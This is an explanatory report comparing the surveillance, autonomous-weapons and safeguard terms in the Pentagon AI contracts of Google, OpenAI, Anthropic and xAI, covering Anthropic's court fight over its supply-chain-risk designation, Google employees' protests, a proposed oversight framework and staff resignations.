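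The Pentagon agreed not to let the AI "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The AI also may not make other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a person to approve. The clause cites the 2023 version of the Pentagon's weapons directive and repeats the requirement to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions before deployment.

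OpenAI's original surveillance clause offered little protection. It required the Pentagon to follow existing surveillance law when handling private information, and it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. "US persons" is a legal term that mainly means citizens and permanent residents. A government lawyer could argue that records for sale to anyone are not private. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, the wording left phone locations, web browsing and financial records from data brokers "up for grabs".

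After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including with "commercially acquired" personal information.

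OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. OpenAI's statement quotes no contract language for this exclusion. It says serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but in a post quoted by Axios, Altman referred to "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification sounds easier to arrange, though either would need OpenAI's consent.

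OpenAI's strongest claims in the statement are about technology. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs around its models. It says it provides the models only through the cloud, never on devices such as a drone's onboard computer, and can run and update classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. It also says that engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". None of this appears in the contract language that OpenAI quoted.

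### How much "intentionally" and "applicable laws" take away

Critics concentrated on two phrases in the March text. One was "intentionally", which Tillipman argues could "swallow the prohibition" because the contract has no public definition of domestic surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to summarise a foreign arms dealer's messages, and the summary briefly described 300 Americans who wrote to the dealer, the Pentagon could say it was monitoring the dealer and learned about the Americans by accident. Tillipman proposes defining surveillance to include by-products the user could foresee, or requiring special handling for them.

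A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. The article recalls a March 2013 Senate hearing where Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA did so routinely.

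The word is less useful to the Pentagon if an agency uses a model to profile millions of Americans from bought records. Those profiles are the purpose of the project, so the agency would struggle to call them accidental. It would do better to rely on "consistent with applicable laws". If that phrase means that the sentence bans only illegal surveillance, and buying the records is legal, the project can go ahead. Tillipman leans towards this reading because the rest of OpenAI's deal also defines its limits using laws that the government interprets.

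OpenAI has a good reply, because the second March sentence mentions commercially acquired information, which the government can mostly buy and analyse legally. If the clause banned only illegal surveillance, those words would have very little effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. OpenAI would probably win this argument in court, but getting there is difficult, and the Pentagon would interpret the clause in the meantime.

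Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance." He also told The Intercept that he does not believe the NSA exclusion is in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that gets some of its funding from Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer. But OpenAI could easily refute him by publishing the clause. Its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, instead told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

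The government has since released the 27 February contract with whole sections blacked out. That version predates the March sentences, which the two sides had not yet signed when Axios reported on them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI and Axios's sources for the claim that the sentences are part of the deal.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's restrictions were in force well before the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

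The court describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or change a model after delivering it. The government version of Claude included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. While the two limits were in force, the Pentagon did not treat them as a danger and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

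The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

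On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

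Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

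The talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The court cases

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged both designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

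On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising it. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

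Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Some evidence supports this worry. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to making that call. But it would have been required only for uses that the contract otherwise banned, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving other operations.

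The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

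On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*, reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, no decision was known.

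For now, Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban in one court, but the Pentagon can still exclude it under the other designation. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Even a complete victory would not restore the two limits, because Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a company that asks for fewer limits.

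### How little is known about xAI

The only official description of xAI's terms for classified work is "lawful operational use". The Pentagon applied that phrase on 1 May 2026 to all eight companies in its announcement, including xAI's owner, SpaceX. No wording from xAI's terms on surveillance, weapons or safeguards is public.

Other evidence is indirect. Tillipman recounts that in March, Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, "which I assume will be xAI", would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". Altman was predicting a rival's behavior while defending his own deal to unhappy employees. At the February meeting with Amodei, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. xAI may have been one of them, but the court's account of the meeting does not name them.

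### Are Google's terms weaker, clause by clause?

The table shows what is known on six points. "Published text" means contract wording that a party has published, and "released document" covers court rulings as well as contract papers. Anthropic's column gives its terms before the ban.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" (press report) | "All lawful purposes", consistent with safety and oversight protocols (published text) | "Lawful operational use" (Pentagon statement) | Uses within a special policy, including offensive cyber operations (released document) |
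| Surveillance | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, perhaps with an exception for supervised use (press report) | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons (published text); no use by Pentagon intelligence agencies (company statement) | Not public | No mass surveillance of Americans (released document) |
| Weapons | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control (press report) | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control (published text) | Not public | No lethal autonomous warfare (released document) |
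| Control of safeguards | Google must help adjust them on request (press report) | OpenAI has "full discretion" (company statement) | Not public | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery (released document) |
| Supplier's staff | Briefings, seminars and exercises under the 2025 agreement (released document); role in classified work not public | Cleared engineers and safety researchers (company statement) | Briefings and exercises under the 2025 agreement (released document); role in classified work not public | Supplies models and responds to feedback (released document) |
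| Public text | A few phrases (press report) | Several clauses (published text) and a redacted contract (released document) | Redacted 2025 papers (released document) | The two limits, as described in court (released document), and redacted 2025 papers (released document) |

**Permitted uses.** Google and OpenAI permit nearly the same uses. OpenAI's terms add a reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could try to argue that a reckless but legal use departs from them. The phrase probably adds little protection, because the Pentagon would answer that it writes those protocols.

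OpenAI's text is stronger on surveillance. It says "shall not" where Google's says "should not", which probably creates no enforceable duty. OpenAI's text also mentions purchased data and omits the word "mass", so it could cover the deliberate monitoring of a single American. If OpenAI's agreement really excludes intelligence agencies, its models would be kept out of the profiling project, which an intelligence agency runs. The reported fragments of Google's agreement contain nothing similar.

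Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in two respects. It omits "intentionally", so the Pentagon could not excuse mass surveillance as a by-product of something else. And "domestic" could include everyone inside the United States, whereas OpenAI's "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out tourists, foreign students and most undocumented immigrants. A system that profiled every undocumented immigrant might therefore fall under Google's wording but not OpenAI's. However, the broader wording may not give Google any enforceable right.

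Google's and OpenAI's terms are closer on weapons. OpenAI's clause again has the firmer verb, but it applies only where some other rule "requires human control". The Pentagon's weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not obviously the same. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no policy requires human control over a weapon that has passed the directive's review, in which case OpenAI's clause would not restrict that weapon. OpenAI says its cloud-only arrangement would prevent its models from powering fully autonomous weapons anyway. That seems right for a drone that has lost its connection, but not for headquarters software that sends instructions over a network.

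OpenAI also says its contract locks in the policies of February 2026. In the published clause, the sentence about testing cites a dated directive, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. This could matter soon, because Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to revise the directive.

Google's sentence does not depend on another rule in this way, and it names target selection. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve each of 80 targets that an AI has ranked, OpenAI's clause almost certainly does not apply, because the software gives advice and a person approves each strike, so nothing "independently" directs a weapon. Google's sentence might apply, if ten seconds is not "appropriate" oversight. OpenAI's promise is firm, but Google's wording is broader for this kind of work.

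The terms seem to differ most on safeguards. OpenAI says that it alone decides how its safeguards work, while Google reportedly has to help change its safeguards when the government asks. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI could keep a filter that blocks mass profiling, but Google might have to loosen a similar one. A working filter would also prevent more harm than any contract clause, because it blocks misuse before it happens instead of relying on a lawsuit afterwards.

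But neither account is contract text, and nothing OpenAI has published answers Tillipman's question about which term prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the Pentagon tolerates the safeguards while it needs the models. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", language the company says it rejected.

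OpenAI has probably conceded about as much as Google on vetoes over operational decisions. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it is not known whether Google has an express right to do the same. OpenAI's "shall not" clause would at least make a breach by the Pentagon easier to show.

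Google's sentence is plainly weaker than Anthropic's old policy, which prohibited both uses outright, with no exception for supervised ones. The difference may have been smaller in practice, since Anthropic could not observe or block a forbidden use either, and "lethal autonomous warfare" would probably not have covered the officer with the list of 80 targets. Anthropic would still have had a much better claim that the Pentagon had broken its promise.

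Google's terms are therefore weaker overall than OpenAI's published ones, though not on every point. The main reasons are the choice of verb, the treatment of bought data and the safeguards.

### What a comparison of secret contracts can show

The comparison probably favours OpenAI because the texts became public in different ways. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish while it was trying to calm a backlash, so it had a strong reason to pick reassuring ones. An anonymous source described Google's clauses, including two that Google is unlikely to have chosen to publish. OpenAI's contract may well contain something like Google's no-veto clause in its redacted sections, and Google's may contain a reporting duty or a definition of surveillance that nobody has leaked.

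Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand their contract differently. Comparing the wording of two such contracts can show what each company could argue in a dispute, but not what the Pentagon does with the models or which company's safeguards are still running.

There is better evidence that the companies accepted a common standard for permitted uses. In its 1 May announcement, the Pentagon used the same phrase for all eight companies. The known wording from Google and OpenAI fits that phrase, and Google called its terms "industry-standard". The other six probably accepted a lawful-use clause too.

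The companies may not have accepted the same limits. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but Google's reported sentence on surveillance and weapons shares almost no wording with OpenAI's and closely follows language Google had proposed. The Pentagon therefore seems to have been willing to negotiate these limits company by company, at least with suppliers that asked. It isn't publicly known whether the other six asked to negotiate, or whether their agreements mention surveillance or autonomous weapons.

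## Why did Google accept these terms, and what alternatives were proposed?

Google asked the Pentagon for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The final agreement mentions both, but in language that is probably not binding. No one from either side of the talks has explained why Google accepted this wording. It probably did so mostly because Anthropic had just lost its government business by refusing such terms, and because Google's leaders no longer objected to military work on principle.

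### What Google asked for

During the talks, The Information reported that the two sides were discussing permission for all lawful uses, and that Google wanted to add language preventing the two uses now covered by the "should not" sentence in the final agreement. The exception for human oversight stayed nearly the same, but the restriction itself may have changed, since language that prevents a use sounds like a prohibition, whereas the agreement reportedly uses "should not".

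Google may have asked for "shall not" and given it up during the talks, or its draft may have used "should not" from the start and The Information's source described it generously. Either way, Google could probably have obtained "shall not". OpenAI had published its own "shall not" clause on surveillance eight weeks before Google signed, so Google's lawyers could see that the Pentagon had accepted the wording from a competitor.

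The Pentagon wanted the broad permission for operational flexibility, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Employees who opposed the deal told AFP that even Google's proposed safeguards would be unenforceable, because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI. Nobody has reported who proposed the no-veto clause or the safety-settings clause, but it was presumably the Pentagon, since both are unfavorable to Google.

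### The pressure on both sides

Hegseth's January memo set an 8 July deadline for putting lawful-use wording into AI contracts. Alex Turner, who spent two months trying to stop the deal, cites this deadline in *Why I left Google DeepMind* as one reason Google was unlikely to wait out the pressure. But Google signed ten weeks early, so the deadline cannot be the whole explanation.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was probably a stronger reason. On 8 April an appeals court declined to suspend one of the company's two supply-chain-risk designations, and Google signed less than three weeks later. Google also had a lot of other government work at stake. In 2022 it won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme, according to The Next Web.

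In March Turner wrote a memo for senior colleagues predicting that Google would give in. Turner cited the company's government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying in smaller disputes. According to Turner, managers kept replying that the leadership would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, though outsiders can't check those private conversations.

The Pentagon needed Google too. It was removing Claude from its systems, and Gemini was then almost the only model on its unclassified portal. Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, later said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. The Pentagon's reliance on Gemini gave Google some leverage in the spring, but OpenAI and xAI had already accepted lawful-use terms, so the Pentagon had alternatives.

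Some Pentagon officials also doubted that they could rely on Google, because of Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the military analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 a former official told the New York Times, in an article that Turner quotes, that some in the administration feared Google "could bow out again" even if it agreed to broad use.

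Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and other Google researchers had just added to those fears by signing a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner, who recruited Dean and several of the others, believes the brief made the Pentagon hesitate. It may also have led the Pentagon to seek stricter terms, though nobody has reported such a link. Officials who worried about another staff revolt had an obvious reason to want a written statement that Google could not veto operations.

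### The pledges Google removed in 2025

After Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had an earlier promise. Turner recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that, according to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the sale agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of the laboratory's technology.

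On 4 February 2025, Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, announced new principles that dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the revision was "raising more questions than answers".

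In a later interview, Hassabis said Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He said this work would also help the company in regulated fields such as banking and health care. He insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying their core had always been a judgement that the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

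The new text replaced the 2018 list of things Google would not do, however attractive they looked at the time, with case-by-case judgement. Turner objects that a principle is useful only if it stops people from talking themselves into an exception. Hassabis's argument about democracies is harder to dismiss, but it only supports working with the military in general, and Google could have helped the Pentagon with missile defence while still excluding mass profiling.

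The old pledges might not have blocked the April amendment, because Gemini is a general-purpose model and injuring people is not its principal purpose. But the pledges would have given Google's negotiators a published reason to refuse target selection, much as Anthropic could point to its existing usage policy. By 2026 Google had no public commitment that clearly conflicted with what the Pentagon wanted.

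### Google's defence

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended the deal in a memo to staff on 28 April. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days". He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He added that Google had done classified work before, including in cyber security and translation for diplomats.

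Walker accepted that AI tools are "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for use with autonomous weapons, without appropriate human oversight. He wrote that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". A Google spokesperson told reporters that the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of technology firms supporting national security.

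The comparison with other labs is accurate about what the agreement permits but misleading about its limits, because OpenAI's published terms are firmer on surveillance and Anthropic had refused to sign. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

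Walker also pointed out in the memo that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a refusal by Google would have kept AI out of surveillance, but it is a weaker justification for the terms. If open-source models were good enough for the Pentagon, Google could have held out for better wording without harming national security. If Gemini was much better, then both the decision to supply it and the terms mattered.

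In October a Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes following its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. The statement appears in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the BBC's report. The statement is hard to reconcile with the April amendment, which permits use for any lawful government purpose and so probably displaces the acceptable-use policy.

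### What the employees objected to

In February about 250 employees, mostly from Google DeepMind, petitioned Dean to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control. In the April letter to Pichai, more than 600 people, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked Google to refuse all classified work.

The signers' main argument was that on a network cut off from the internet, harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". One organiser told AFP that these might include "profiling individuals or targeting innocent civilians". The signers wanted to keep Gemini off such networks altogether, because even a careful list of forbidden uses gives little protection if Google cannot see what the military does with the model.

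That position is consistent, but it would also have ruled out harmless work, such as translating secret documents or planning repairs. Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

The letter came too late to affect the terms. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared only hours before the two sides signed. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the Maven total, and that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never announced it internally. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said the response was also weaker because layoffs had made staff more cautious and Google had closed its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that people once used to organise.

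Maven was also easier to stop because it was a single project that Google could decline to renew, and no rival had yet agreed to do the same work on the Pentagon's terms. Two people close to the campaign told the Financial Times that after the April signing, its organisers turned to demanding more transparency and better oversight.

### Turner's counteroffer

Turner wanted Google to have an alternative ready, and in March 2026 used vacation days to write a 25-page framework of contract language and internal oversight. Turner sent it to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They passed Turner on to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said a response would take months. Google signed the agreement before Turner heard back.

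Turner later published a version for any AI company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which may differ in places from what Google received. It has two standards for how governments may use the AI and a system for checking whether contracts meet them.

The first standard would have replaced the autonomous-weapons part of Google's sentence. The standard requires human control over each decision to use force against a particular target. An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about the target and the risk to civilians. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly fails the standard, even if a person is nominally in charge.

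Under this rule, the headquarters in the earlier example could hardly defend giving an officer ten seconds for each of 80 targets. It also could not argue that Gemini only makes suggestions, because the standard covers any AI that materially contributes to selecting targets. The standard exempts defences against incoming missiles. Turner kept the word "appropriate", but tied it to factors such as the time per decision, the number of recommendations per reviewer and the quality of the information. The standard sets no minimum time, so the two sides could still disagree about whether two minutes was enough.

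The second standard covers profiling, a term Turner prefers to "surveillance" because the government can say that surveillance means only collecting data. It would forbid using AI to turn bulk data, including records bought from brokers, into profiles or risk scores of people, unless investigators have already identified those people from facts specific to them. An agency would also need a judge's approval for each person who is a US citizen or permanent resident, wherever they are, and for anyone else on US soil.

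Turner's standard would end the profiling of millions of Americans from bought records, including the parts that current law allows. The reported sentence in Google's agreement might not restrict this profiling at all. People abroad would get weaker protection under Turner's standard, with exceptions for areas of armed conflict.

Turner also proposed changing the permission to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. If the Pentagon insisted on lawful-use wording, Google's general counsel and a few reviewers with security clearances would have to see the legal memos explaining why each intended use was lawful. Google could then decline uses that were lawful but violated its standards. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. None of the reported clauses gives Google this access, so it may have to take the government's word that a secret use is legal.

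Turner was willing to compromise on safety filters but not on monitoring. Under Turner's proposal, Google could loosen a filter after an internal review if, for instance, it blocked a legitimate damage report. Google would keep sole discretion over its safeguards, whereas the reported clause obliges it to help adjust them when the government asks. Google would also need the technical ability to suspend the service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation.

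Google would supply its models for anything involving targeting or profiling only where it could monitor them. Disconnected networks would get narrower models for tasks such as translation, with the ability to select targets or profile people removed as far as possible. The licences would expire after 12 months.

These rules conflict most sharply with what the Pentagon was buying. If Google could suspend the service, it would have something close to the veto that the no-veto clause denies it, and a commander would reasonably worry about losing a tool during a battle. Turner's text lets Google impose narrower restrictions if a shutdown would endanger people, but Google would still decide. The framework would also keep general-purpose Gemini off any classified network that Google could not monitor. Google might have solved this by running a classified data centre itself, with cleared employees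 watching for violations.

Inside Google, a review body of seven senior staff would examine sensitive contracts before anyone signed them, normally within ten business days. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that serve government customers. The seventh would be someone from outside engineering, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. The body could declare that a contract broke the standards, but the chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead anyway by giving written reasons. AI staff would get a yearly report on how often that had happened. The body could block only the removal of monitoring and shut-off tools.

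No reported clause corresponds to this body, which would have been Google's own. It might have made a bad deal more embarrassing to sign, but a chief executive under enough pressure could have signed anyway. It also depended heavily on the chief scientist, who would appoint its members. At a lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body himself, but Dean did not take up the idea.

### Would the Pentagon have refused?

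Turner accepts that it would have. xAI would still have supplied its models, and the Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic how it treated a company that insisted on limits.

Turner replies that Google could then have walked away. This is a good answer to the moral question of what Google should take part in, but walking away would not have bound the Pentagon to stricter terms. Turner also thinks Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence sooner. Three leading developers would have been much harder to replace than one. But OpenAI signed on 27 February, before Turner had written the framework. Google's executives would therefore have had to organise a coalition in January or February, and there is no public sign that they tried.

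Google could have made a smaller request, with a better chance of success, by asking for OpenAI's "shall not" clause word for word. That clause mentioned commercially bought data, and OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The clause has weaknesses, but the Pentagon would have struggled to explain why it would refuse Google a promise it had made to OpenAI. Nobody has reported whether Google asked for the clause.

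### The drone contest

Google did turn down one military project. On 11 February 2026, it told the government it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg, quoted by Turner, reported from internal records that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

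The withdrawal is good evidence that Google's internal review could stop a project, even when money was available and the Pentagon was watching. No reported clause in the April amendment requires Google to enter such contests, so it can presumably still decline them.

Turner gives Google credit for this but considers it weak evidence about the April deal. Ethics reviewers can read the description of a drone swarm contest and reject it, but under a general permission, the Pentagon can use Gemini to help select targets without sending Google a proposal to review. Turner is right about work the military does on its own. But if the Pentagon needed Google's engineers to build a custom targeting tool, Google would at least learn about the request and might be able to refuse.

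### Who left, and why

Turner left on 9 June and has said the deal was the reason. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, announced his departure at about the same time. He said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) links his decision to the company's Pentagon contracts.

Dean left by early August to found a company with three other senior AI researchers, and said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. He had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner wrote that Dean had honoured it by leaving. But Turner acknowledged that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

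Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote the day after the signing that he felt "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He resigned in early October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings, and that the company seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon used its models. He also left because he doubted that Google could develop superintelligent AI safely.

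Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned later that month over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on running electrical grids more efficiently. She began to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

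The BBC spoke to other DeepMind workers who had left or were about to leave over military contracts. More may have left for this reason than the public cases suggest. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and others with similar contracts may have left without giving a reason.
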